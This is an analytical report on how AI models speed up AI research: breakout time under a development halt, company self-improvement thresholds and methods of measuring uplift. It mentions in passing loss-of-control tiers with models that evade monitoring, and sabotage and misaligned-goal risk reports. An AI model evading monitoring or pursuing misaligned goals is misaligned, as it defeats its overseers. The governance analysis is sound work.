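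If this reasoning is right, a multiplier of five has no special significance. Whether progress becomes self-sustaining depends on how much each new model adds. A jump from 1.5 to 2 between two similar models could be enough, while a fivefold gain built up over many generations might not be. Acceleration may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making code run efficiently on chips. If that code already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double it.

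A feedback loop that fades can still undermine a halt. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is only 0.7 and AI that has just automated all AI research doubles software capacity in a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. A halt that froze the number of chips but allowed research to continue would not prevent this. The value of r also affects how a violator's multiplier changes on the way to a dangerous system. With the average values that Chan and colleagues use, the multiplier would triple after about four doublings of software, but with r below 1 it would fall.

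### Why outsiders get a different multiplier

Developers measure uplift among their own staff, who use the company's chips. During a halt, the concern is people who have downloaded the model, and their speed-up could be smaller or larger than the staff's.

The most obvious difference is in chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person one working day. If the model were as good as an expert, it could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. An outsider with a thousandth of that capacity would still have the equivalent of 20,000. Neither would be short of labour, but the outsider would have far fewer chips left for experiments.

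If the outsider runs the model on half of those chips and keeps the other half for experiments, a fivefold multiplier requires 50 times the labour under the square-root formula, instead of 25 times. Leading companies also have to divide their chips between the two uses. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. But leading companies can set aside some chips for the model and still run large experiments.

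However, an outsider may gain more in relative terms because it starts with so few researchers. In this example, which uses invented numbers, it takes ten chips to run the equivalent of one researcher, and both sides use half their chips for the model.

| | Leading laboratory | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Human researchers | 1,000 | 10 |
| Labour with the model | 6 times as much | 51 times as much |
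| Progress multiplier | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Pace (laboratory without the model = 1) | 1.7 | 0.16 |

The outsider is still about ten times slower than the laboratory. But the outsider's breakout time has fallen to a fifth, while the laboratory would have measured a multiplier of only 1.7 in its test. The two results differ because the outsider has more chips per researcher. A state that has bought or smuggled plenty of chips but lacks experts gains the most from a free research model, while a university group with many experts and few chips gains little.

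This advantage depends on the model being able to do nearly all of the work. If a fifth of the work still needs people, the outsider's ten researchers can get through at most five times as much as before, and the progress multiplier can't exceed 2.2, however cheap the model is to run. The relative gain for outsiders would therefore grow sharply as models approach full automation, so a low multiplier measured on one generation of models doesn't reliably predict a low one for the next.

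The example also leaves out know-how. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies have unmatched data on their own workflows, and much of what they know about training is unpublished. Barnett and Scher suggest that secret projects might find algorithmic progress harder during a long halt, because ideas get harder to find and years of private research could widen the gap between public knowledge and the state of the art. It is unclear how much private know-how a downloaded model would contain.

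Better algorithms may also bring smaller gains to someone with fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the efficiency of the main phase of training improves 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If that pattern holds, an outsider could discover the same improvements as a leading laboratory but gain less capability from them. This is probably the best reason to think that chip controls would still work after a release, although the pattern may exist only because companies have been looking for algorithms that suit large clusters.

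### What the number should apply to

Breakout time depends heavily on which meaning is used. In the earlier example, a secret project's multiplier triples by the time it becomes dangerous. If the project starts with a progress multiplier of five, it needs 2.2 years. If "5x" means output per researcher, the multiplier starts at about 2.2 and the project needs 4.9 years. If it means a fivefold speed-up on half of a researcher's tasks, the project needs about 8.5 years.

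Eth and Davidson suggest a threshold that avoids this ambiguity. Companies would avoid building systems that speed up software progress across the whole field beyond some limit, for example five times its recent pace, unless they had specific protections in place. This limit is a progress multiplier, although they propose it for development rather than release. But the recent pace already includes help from AI, so the baseline would rise with each new model. If each model doubled the pace of progress, none would break the rule, yet after three models the field would be moving eight times as fast. A release rule needs a fixed baseline, such as the pace of a laboratory without AI help.

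The threshold also has to specify whose progress counts. If governments want three years of breakout time, a fivefold progress multiplier for a plausible violator would be a strong reason to withhold a model, because on the assumptions above they could allow a multiplier of only 3.7. A fivefold gain in the developer's own output is weaker evidence. It shows that the model does at least 80 percent of the work, but not how much faster someone with different chips and staff would get to a dangerous system. A result below five doesn't show that the model is safe to release either, since the laboratory in the example would have measured 1.7 and released a model that made the outsider five times faster.

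## The AI research thresholds in company policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set thresholds for how much a model may speed up AI research before they must act. Both compare the speed-up with a fixed period in the past, as a release rule would also need to. But they wrote these thresholds to decide how carefully to guard and supervise their own models, and they hardly address who else may hold such a model.

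### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement was part of a broader category, model autonomy, until April 2025, when OpenAI made it a separate category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and could have consequences that are hard to predict. Each category has two levels. High is for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks, and Critical is for those that could create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

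A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI does not give a multiplier for this. If the assistant gets as much done as the researcher, the company has twice the labour, and under the square-root formula it makes progress about 1.4 times faster. This rough estimate is probably too high, since an engineer can't do everything a researcher does.

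At High, OpenAI requires strong security, including strict limits on who can access the model and round-the-clock monitoring. Unlike in the other two categories, it does not list safeguards against misuse at this level. It treats the level mainly as a warning that it should by then have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require.

A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI accepts either of two signs that this has happened:

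- The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI does not define this further.
- The lagging indicator is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

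If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified these measures, although the framework elsewhere requires the safeguards to be in place during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee then decides. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

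OpenAI has a second set of levels in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with Californian and European law. The framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the top tier outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and can evade monitoring. The tier definitions don't include a research multiplier, and OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

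### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity, and said the company needed a broader approach than the current framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds.

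OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still applied the 2025 levels. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for a structured argument about risk before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning could continue, and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 18, describes the safeguards for research, internal use and external release. The April 2025 wording is therefore probably still in force, but anyone who bases a rule on it should expect the definitions to change.

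OpenAI's ratings of Astra show why it matters which Critical level Barnett and Scher meant. The company rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity but below High, the level beneath Critical, for self-improvement. A rule against spreading any Critical model would therefore have covered Astra, but one that applied only to the self-improvement level would not.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold more often. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, links levels of capability to safeguards. On March 31, 2025, the company split its AI research threshold in two, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. The upper level was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling combines growth in computing power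 with better algorithms.

The lower level became hard to apply before Anthropic judged that any model had crossed it. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the level, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the level would have required Anthropic to identify the main risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the level.

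Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which described the AI research threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which capabilities improve.

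Anthropic says the clarification did not significantly change the policy. But under the square-root formula, doubling the pace of progress requires four times the productivity, so a reader who had understood the threshold as a doubling of productivity would have expected it to apply much earlier than it will.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. Version 3 dropped that general commitment. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, "even if not required by the RSP", though a company is always free to stop its own work.

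The new policy relies more on publication. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, along with Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of these reports and approve the reviewers. As of July 2026, the latest version was 3.3, which took effect on May 26. Anthropic's list of changes for that version includes a revised threshold for chemical and biological weapons but no change to the AI research threshold.

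### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, gave a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of its lower level for machine learning research. The September 2025 version dropped this figure and refers only to a substantial acceleration over historical rates. A model reaches the higher level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. DeepMind calls for stronger security at these levels, and for a documented safety argument before external release or large-scale internal use.

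DeepMind's original reasons for this are closer to Barnett and Scher's concern than anything in OpenAI's framework is. In 2024 it warned that unrestricted access to such a model could help a hostile actor build more powerful ones, and that theft of the weights could have a lasting effect on society's ability to govern AI. DeepMind concluded that developers should secure the weights, and the same reasoning would count against publishing them.

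Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither set a threshold for AI research, although both companies had released large models with open weights.

The table compares the definitions. "Not stated" means that the company gives no figure.

| Level | Quantity measured | Baseline | Multiplier | Duration | Consequence | Open release |
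|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Help to each researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Strong security | A reason to reassess the model |
| OpenAI Critical, leading indicator | Skill of a research agent | Human scientists | "Superhuman" | Not stated | Halt development until a safeguard standard exists | A reason to reassess the model |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | Time per model generation | 2024 | 5 | Several months | Halt development until a safeguard standard exists | A reason to reassess the model |
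| Anthropic, version 3.1 | Progress in overall AI capabilities | 2018–2024 | 2 | Two years' progress in one | No general duty to pause | Not in the threshold |
| DeepMind, lower level | Pace of AI progress | Historical rates | "Substantial" | Not stated | Security and a safety argument | Not in the threshold |
| DeepMind, higher level | Work of a Google research team | A human team at similar cost | Full automation | Not stated | Security and a safety argument | Not in the threshold |

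### How much progress could pass before Critical applies

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's lagging indicator triggers too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI certifies itself.

The post's main figure is that about three years of progress could accumulate before the indicator triggers. The critic takes "several months" to mean six, and assumes that progress jumps to five times its normal pace and stays there. Six months at that pace is 2.5 years of progress, which the critic rounds up to three. If each generation took four weeks, as in OpenAI's example, those six months would cover six generations of models.

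Both assumptions are open to question. "Several months" could mean three, which would lower the answer. But a model that has just made research five times faster will probably help build one that makes it faster still, which would raise the answer. If the pace keeps doubling every six months, it rises from five to ten times the original pace during a six-month wait, and the progress in that time is (10 − 5) / (2 × ln 2) ≈ 3.6 years' worth at the original pace.

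| Length of the wait | Progress if the pace stays at 5 times normal | Progress if the pace doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.25 years | 1.5 years |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |

The wait is only the last part of the acceleration. At the same rate of doubling, a company would take about 14 months to go from the normal pace to five times that pace, making 2.9 years of progress on the way. By the time the indicator triggered, the company would have made about 6.5 years of progress in 20 months. Three years of progress is a fair estimate for the lagging indicator alone, and may well be too low.

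One reply is that OpenAI doesn't have to wait for the lagging indicator, because the leading indicator is enough on its own. The critic objects that a model already better at AI research than the best humans is too late a warning. This objection seems too quick, because if a shortage of chips limits progress to, say, four times the normal pace, the lagging indicator will never trigger, however good the models become. A superhuman research agent would then be the only visible sign that a model had reached Critical.

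The leading indicator's main weakness is that OpenAI has not said how it would recognise an agent that meets it. The self-improvement tests in OpenAI's Astra card cover narrower skills, such as debugging experiments, speeding up code for particular chips and training small models. A model could do very well on all of these tests and still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question.

OpenAI can also act on a forecast instead of waiting for three years of progress. It says that models it expects to reach Critical need extra safeguards during development, and in August it slowed some of its work because of preliminary evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities. But a company that wants to continue can forecast that its next model will fall short of Critical.

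The High threshold is less disputed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, judged that the self-improvement threshold for High "is not too high" and that models below it aren't scary in this respect. This is compatible with the LessWrong critique because the problem is the gap between High and Critical, where progress could go from about 1.4 times the normal pace to five times while OpenAI's entry for this category requires nothing beyond the security already required at High.

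### Whether anyone can measure it

The critic points out that OpenAI never defines a generational improvement or explains how to compare one release with another. As a result, OpenAI could appear to have sped up by releasing smaller updates more often, or to have slowed down by saving up its improvements for one large release.

The critic prefers Anthropic's twofold threshold to OpenAI's fivefold one, and a lower threshold does trigger sooner. If the pace of progress doubles every six months, it reaches twice the normal pace after six months, whereas OpenAI's lagging indicator would take 20 months to trigger. But if Anthropic waited for a full year of doubled progress before acting, AI would advance by two years' worth of normal progress in that time, not much less than the 2.5 years in the critic's example. Anthropic would have to act on a projection to get the full benefit of the lower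 threshold.

Crossing a lower threshold is also harder to detect. The critic cites an estimate from Epoch AI of how quickly training algorithms improve, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Because the ends of that range differ by a factor of three, a doubling of the pace could go unnoticed, while a fivefold change should eventually show. The critic suspects that even a fivefold acceleration over a few months could go undetected, because many recent gains come from later stages of training that researchers measure less well. If so, crossing either company's threshold would be hard to detect, and Anthropic's would be harder than OpenAI's.

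The post's criticism of self-certification is well founded. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category that had no external evaluator in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI commits to outside testing of capabilities only where it decides that a release warrants it and where such testing is available and feasible. Outside testing would solve only part of the problem, though, because evaluators would also need the company's records of how quickly its models improved and why to check the lagging indicator.

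The critic's replacement avoids this problem. OpenAI would halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by the evaluation group METR, passes two months at a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-month horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two months. An independent body would decide whether a model had passed the threshold. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long to produce a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

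The critic expected the world to have roughly two years to prepare, with horizons doubling every 3.5 months. That may be an overestimate. Two years is about seven doublings, which multiply the horizon by more than 100. Two months of full-time work is about 340 hours, so the estimate implies a starting horizon of about three hours. If models can already handle an eight-hour task, the horizon would reach 340 hours in about 19 months.

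The proposal's great advantage is that a time horizon is a property of the model, so an outside body can measure it before release without knowing OpenAI's pace of research. However, nobody has worked out what research multiplier a two-month horizon corresponds to, and a halt depends on that multiplier. A model might complete long programming projects but add little to progress because a shortage of chips still delays experiments.

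### Using the levels to limit proliferation

The breakout formula gives a rough idea of what each company's level would allow if governments used it as the limit for open release. The next table uses the same invented numbers as before, in which a violator works at a fifth of a leading laboratory's pace and its progress multiplier triples on the way to danger. The table treats each company's level as the violator's starting multiplier.

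| Level used as the limit | Starting multiplier | Breakout time if danger is 4 years away | Breakout time if danger is 2 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | About 1.4 | 7.8 years | 3.9 years |
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | 2 | 5.5 years | 2.7 years |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging indicator | 5 | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |

If governments want three years, the Critical threshold is too high in both cases, which is one reason to doubt Barnett and Scher's choice of it as an example. Anthropic's threshold is safe in one case and slightly too high in the other, and High is safe in both. The outsider's multiplier may also be larger than the one the company measured, since a multiplier depends on how many chips and researchers each has.

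The lagging indicator does even worse once the wait is counted. If danger is four years of normal progress away when the pace reaches five times normal, six months at that pace use up 2.5 of those years. A violator who then receives the latest model has only 1.5 years of normal progress left to make, so the breakout time falls from 4 years to 1.5 even though the multiplier is still five. A company can tolerate some delay when it is worried about losing oversight of its own research, because it can still stop. But a release rule has to be applied before the model is out, and several months of internal use is a lot to require of a company that wants to publish the model next week.

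OpenAI's High threshold may already work as a limit on open release, even though OpenAI doesn't describe it as one. At that level, OpenAI must strictly limit access to the model and protect it from theft. Publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of these protections. OpenAI could still argue that they apply only to models it has chosen to keep closed. It lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new assessment, but doesn't say that a High model must stay closed.

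OpenAI's framework tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A release that let fifty more organisations do frontier research would cause none of this directly. An assessor who followed the framework faithfully could therefore approve it, and the assessment would not record the release's effect on a future halt.

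The companies can also revise these promises. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since it split the threshold in March 2025. OpenAI is rewriting its framework just as models reach the upper levels, and it may relax its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a comparable model without them. Revision is reasonable for a company learning to manage its own risks, but a limit on proliferation would have to hold for every developer, including those with no threshold for AI research. A government borrowing wording would do better to start from OpenAI's High threshold than from Critical, and to ask how much the model helps a well-equipped outsider rather than OpenAI's own researchers.

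## Measuring how much a model speeds up AI research

It is hard to measure how much a model would help a well-equipped outsider before any outsider has it. Evaluators rely on scores on sample tasks, timed experiments with volunteers, staff surveys and AI companies' own records. Task scores are the easiest to collect before a release, but they are the least direct measure of how much the model multiplies the pace of research. Company records are the most direct measure, but they arrive late and outsiders can rarely check them.

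### Task benchmarks

In November 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, such as making GPU code run faster or using small training runs to predict the best settings for a large one. METR compared the scores of 61 human experts with those of AI agents, which are models that can run code and act on the results. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agents.

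Many tests of this kind have since become too easy for models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark in which models try to reproduce the results of published papers. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark, meaning that their scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. A saturated test can't show that a model is below a threshold, because it gives only a lower limit on what the model can do.

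Benchmarks saturate quickly partly because most of them use tasks that a computer can score. Developers can train models on similar tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, so scores tend to rise faster than skill at work that is harder to check. Saturation also makes long-run trends hard to track, because models from 2023 and 2026 were tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on one scale, so that a middling score on a hard benchmark can indicate greater capability than a perfect score on an easy one.

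METR's newer tests leave more room for higher scores. One uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, before its November release. METR judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1", an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers, largely because of its performance on a budget version of the speedrun.

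Models do worse when the work requires judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task was to design evaluations that METR could use, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is quite AI research, but choosing a good experiment probably takes more of this kind of judgment than making code run faster.

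Even on programming tasks, a passing score can overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* describe a study of SWE-bench Verified, a popular test in which models fix bugs in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automated tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index.

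### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizons, using tasks from RE-Bench and from a larger set called HCAST, along with 66 new, shorter tasks. METR timed skilled people on the tasks, had models attempt them, and fitted a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

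Horizons have grown faster since then. Newsroom America puts the doubling time on METR's plot at four months. Anthropic reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on LessWrong, also describes the old set of tasks as mostly saturated at the 50 percent level. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but timing enough people on tasks that take days is expensive.

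As a result, METR often has to estimate how long people would take. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its best estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older set.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 16 hours could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

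An error of that size matters less for a forecast than for a single release decision. The LessWrong critic's proposed limit of two months, or about 340 hours, is 4.4 doublings above 16 hours. At four months per doubling, the best models would take about 18 months to reach it, and being wrong by a factor of 2.3 would move that date by about five months. In a release decision, the same error could easily put a model on the wrong side of the limit.

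Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

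No accepted formula converts a model's time horizon into a progress multiplier. METR's staff held a tabletop exercise in which they acted as if they had models with 200-hour horizons. This is a sensible way to explore the question, but the results depend on their guesses about what such models could do.

### Controlled trials

A trial can measure speed-up directly by timing people with and without a model. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. Beforehand they expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

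The models of early 2025 are long out of date, and METR has had trouble repeating the trial with newer ones. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who gain a lot from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, so METR (2026) thought its new estimate was probably too low. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it described its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

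METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

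This was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure, the kind models do best. The figure is also a gain over an older model, Opus 4.6. If, hypothetically, Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be on their own, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast.

### Staff surveys

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy, and it covers kinds of work that nobody has managed to study in a trial, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had cut their working time to 80 percent of normal when it had raised it to 119 percent, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If researchers who report a twofold speed-up were wrong by the same factor, their true speed-up would be about 1.3-fold. The error may be smaller now that people have more experience with AI, but no recent trial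 has measured it.

In its May 2026 survey, METR asked respondents one question about how much faster AI tools make them and three about how much more value they produce, since extra speed doesn't always add much value. METR still considers surveys flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions, and uses them to complement other evidence.

When Anthropic assessed the risks of automated research in February 2026, it relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR concluded in a May 2026 review that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the number of respondents and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

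### Records from inside the companies

AI companies can see what their own researchers do with a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. This measures effort rather than results, since an agent that fails all day adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. Spending has the same drawback. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher's daily AI use rose from more than $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in the company's November report, but research at OpenAI is unlikely to have sped up fourfold in that time.

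Success rates are more informative. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November report, estimates that agents working without help completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that agents failed at 75 percent of the tasks that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a trained model.

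These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If they mostly delegate work they expect an agent to manage, the rate overstates the share of all research the agent could do. OpenAI says researchers have delegated harder work each month, which would make the rate understate how much the agents have improved. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

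Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day into its software as they did before AI. METR's July 2026 note converts this into a gain per researcher. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and their other work has not changed, a standard economic formula gives a gain of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. METR found that other standard formulas also give more than two. All these estimates assume that a line of code is as useful as before, but AI may write longer code than people do. If half of the code were padding, the real increase would be fourfold and the first formula would give a gain of two.

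### Pretraining loss and capability scores

In November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

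Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, presented the company's own loss curve but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which now teaches models much of what they know about writing code and solving scientific problems. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Developers could also change a model's measured loss by rearranging its training or the format of the test, and a limit on loss would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

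Loss is also a limited measure of uplift because each company calculates it on its own code, so outsiders can compare slopes but not levels. Loss falls for many reasons, including more chips and better data, and a sevenfold change in its slope does not mean that AI made research seven times faster.

METR came closest to measuring a progress multiplier when its staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a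 multiplier nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than its rivals'.

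METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought something other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. That is consistent with the concern about proliferation, but it means a government or a rival company has to trust METR's judgment. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts the same month, mainly because of an estimate that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Its members now think AI able to replace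 the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

### How far each result is from a progress multiplier

Most of these figures become much smaller when converted to a progress multiplier. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a typical calculation, in which engineers working 1.6 times as fast speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. The calculation accounts for the bottlenecks in people's time and chips, and for the fact that better algorithms produce only about 60 to 80 percent of progress.

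The next table gives similar conversions, using the square-root formula from earlier wherever a result concerns labour. The conversion for OpenAI assumes that a typical task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a person redoes every failed task from scratch.

| Evidence | Reported result | Rough progress multiplier | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fixed-task trial | 1.8 times as fast as with an older model | 1.1 over the older model | The gain applies to half of research work |
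| OpenAI's task records | 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks done unaided | 1.2 | All research consists of such tasks |
| Anthropic's merged code | 8 times as much code | 1.7 | Each line is as useful as before |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Capabilities improving twice as fast | 1.8 | AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration |

The figures in the third column measure slightly different things. METR compared Anthropic's pace with a period when its staff already had some help from AI, so the multiplier over working without AI should be somewhat higher than 1.8. The first row leaves out whatever the older model contributed. Anthropic's staff also had stronger models than the public did. Still, all four results are far below five.

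They are near or above at least one threshold that a halt might require. Under the earlier assumptions, three years of breakout time means a public model's starting multiplier can be at most 1.8 if danger is two years of normal progress away, or 3.7 if it is four.

### How companies reached their verdicts

In September, OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement, based mostly on tests of narrower skills. That month it also said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two statements are compatible, because High requires a model to give everyone the equivalent of a mid-career research engineer. The November figures also support the rating, because a mid-career engineer would surely succeed at more than a quarter of the tasks that involve inference code.

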